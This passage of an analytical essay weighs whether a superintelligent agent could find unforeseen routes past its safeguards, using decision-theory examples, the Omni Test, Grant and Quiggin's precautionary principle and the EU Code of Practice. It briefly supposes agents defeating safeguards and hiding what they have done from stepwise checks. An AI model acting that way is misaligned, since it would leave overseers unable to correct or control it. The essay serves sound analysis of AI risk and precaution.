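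Whether the one-in-three figure is reasonable depends on which kind of uncontainability it describes. It is far too low for ordinary uncontainability in a superintelligence with a wide choice of actions, since nobody can consider every strategy open even to a strong Go program. Strong uncontainability is harder to judge. People came to understand Urania's detectors, AlphaZero's chess plans and the flaws in old software after studying them, which suggests that many surprises do not meet the strong condition. The figure does not support the forecast that an agent will defeat its safeguards, because that would also require a route that meets all five conditions for discovery.

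The single minimum also covers very different systems. One might only write short answers to chemistry questions, while another runs a laboratory and has internet access. The laboratory system can use many more routes, so a more useful minimum would rise with an agent's access to the world.

Arbital's working notes connect the proposal to the "Omni Test", which an AI system passes if it would still be safe after suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. Designers who rely on having found a narrow domain violate this test. Taken literally, the test would also rule out the proof oracle, whose safety depends on how little it can do. The test is more practical as advice not to make narrow options the only protection.

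### What caution follows

Past surprises are a good reason to say that we cannot rule out an unlisted route, but not enough to say that an agent will find one. Someone who can't rule out an event might think its probability is one in a million or 99 per cent.

A small probability can justify caution. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £1 billion. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is more than one in a thousand. Someone who puts the chance at one in three and someone who puts it at one in thirty should both buy it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If the safeguard costs £100 million, it is worth buying only if the chance is above one in ten, and their disagreement matters because only the first person should buy it.

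Grant and Quiggin examine a stricter rule, the strong precautionary principle, under which people reject any option that could turn out badly in ways they have not considered. The rule is an improvement only if the option people would otherwise choose is worse on average, once unforeseen consequences are included, than a safe option whose consequences they understand.

For example, a company might expect to earn £10 million by releasing an AI system. Unknown to the company, there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that nobody has thought of. If the disaster would cost £500 million, the average result is a loss:

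0.95 × £10 million − 0.05 × £500 million = −£15.5 million

If the disaster would cost £100 million, the average result is a gain of £4.5 million, and the strict rule makes the company worse off. The company can't do this calculation when it has to decide, because it doesn't know about the disaster. At best, it can look at how similar decisions turned out.

Surprises can also be pleasant. Grant and Quiggin point out that the best research results are often unpredicted, and they suggest a budget for projects whose foreseeable benefits fall slightly short of their costs. An argument for caution therefore needs some reason to expect bad or irreversible surprises. That reason is fairly strong when an agent's goals conflict with ours, because the agent would choose routes by how well they serve its own goals.

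Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, though people can still make AI safer. Absolute safety may well be impossible, but unpredictability alone does not prove it. The checkers proof, for example, holds against opponents whose moves nobody can predict. Yampolskiy's conclusion also requires that no comparable guarantee exists for AI systems in the real world.

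The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves its list of risks open. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four named risks from their most advanced models: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other serious risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. The Code calls for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, and for safety margins that allow for uncertainty. Companies can add only the risks that somebody thinks of or comes across, so the margins have to cover the rest.

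Grant and Quiggin's rule for small worlds suggests another precaution. People can let an agent act only in short, reversible steps and check the results after each one. They may then notice an unforeseen consequence while they can still respond. This protects them less if the agent can hide what it has done, or if the harm appears only after many steps that each looked safe.
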